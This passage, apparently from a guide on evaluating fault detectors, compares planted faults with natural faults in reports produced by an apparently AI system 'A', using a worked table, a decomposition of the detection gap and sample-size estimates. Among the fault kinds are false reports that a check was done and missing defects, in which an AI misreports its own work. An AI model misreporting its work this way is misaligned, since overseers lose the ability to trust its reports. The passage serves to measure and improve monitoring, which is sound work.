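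Planted faults can look plausible without matching the mix of faults that occur in use. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of a model's imitation errors for students' work and rated them more plausible than real student errors. But the imitations were mostly clean mistakes in conditions and boundaries, while the real errors were much more varied. Similar text is also limited evidence that planted faults represent real ones. Kong and colleagues report that their planted failures differ from a real dataset by about as much as two real datasets differ from each other, but that comparison covers whole runs and doesn't show whether the faults are equally easy to catch.

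The most direct check is to run the saved natural reports through B, C and D and compare the detection rates. A person can correct each natural report to make its clean twin. Suppose the company gets these results:

| Kind of fault | Share of planted faults | Share of natural faults | Detected when planted | Detected when natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rating | 60% | 20% | 90% | 85% |
| Missing defect | 20% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
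| False report of a check | 20% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| All faults | 100% | 100% | 72% | 38.5% |

Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of kind $k$ among planted and natural faults, and $d_k$ and $e_k$ the corresponding detection rates. The gap between the two overall rates has two parts:

$$\sum_k p_k d_k-\sum_k q_k e_k=\underbrace{\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,d_k}_{\text{wrong mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_k q_k\,(d_k-e_k)}_{\text{planted faults too easy}}.$$

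Of the 33.5-point gap here, 21 points come from the mix of faults and 12.5 from planted faults that are too easy. The company can remove the first part by weighting the planted results by the natural shares, which lowers the planted rate from 72% to 51%. Removing the second part requires new faults. False reports of checks account for nine of the 12.5 points, so the company should rewrite those first, using the natural ones as models. If the planted set is missing a natural kind of fault, weighting can't help, and the company has to add that kind.

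A small sample of natural faults can reveal only large differences in detection rate. Telling a 60% detection rate from a 30% one takes about 40 independent faults of each kind, while telling 90% from 85% takes about 680. Error seeding depends on the same comparison. The company should repeat the comparison whenever it changes A's model or prompt, because a new A may make different mistakes.
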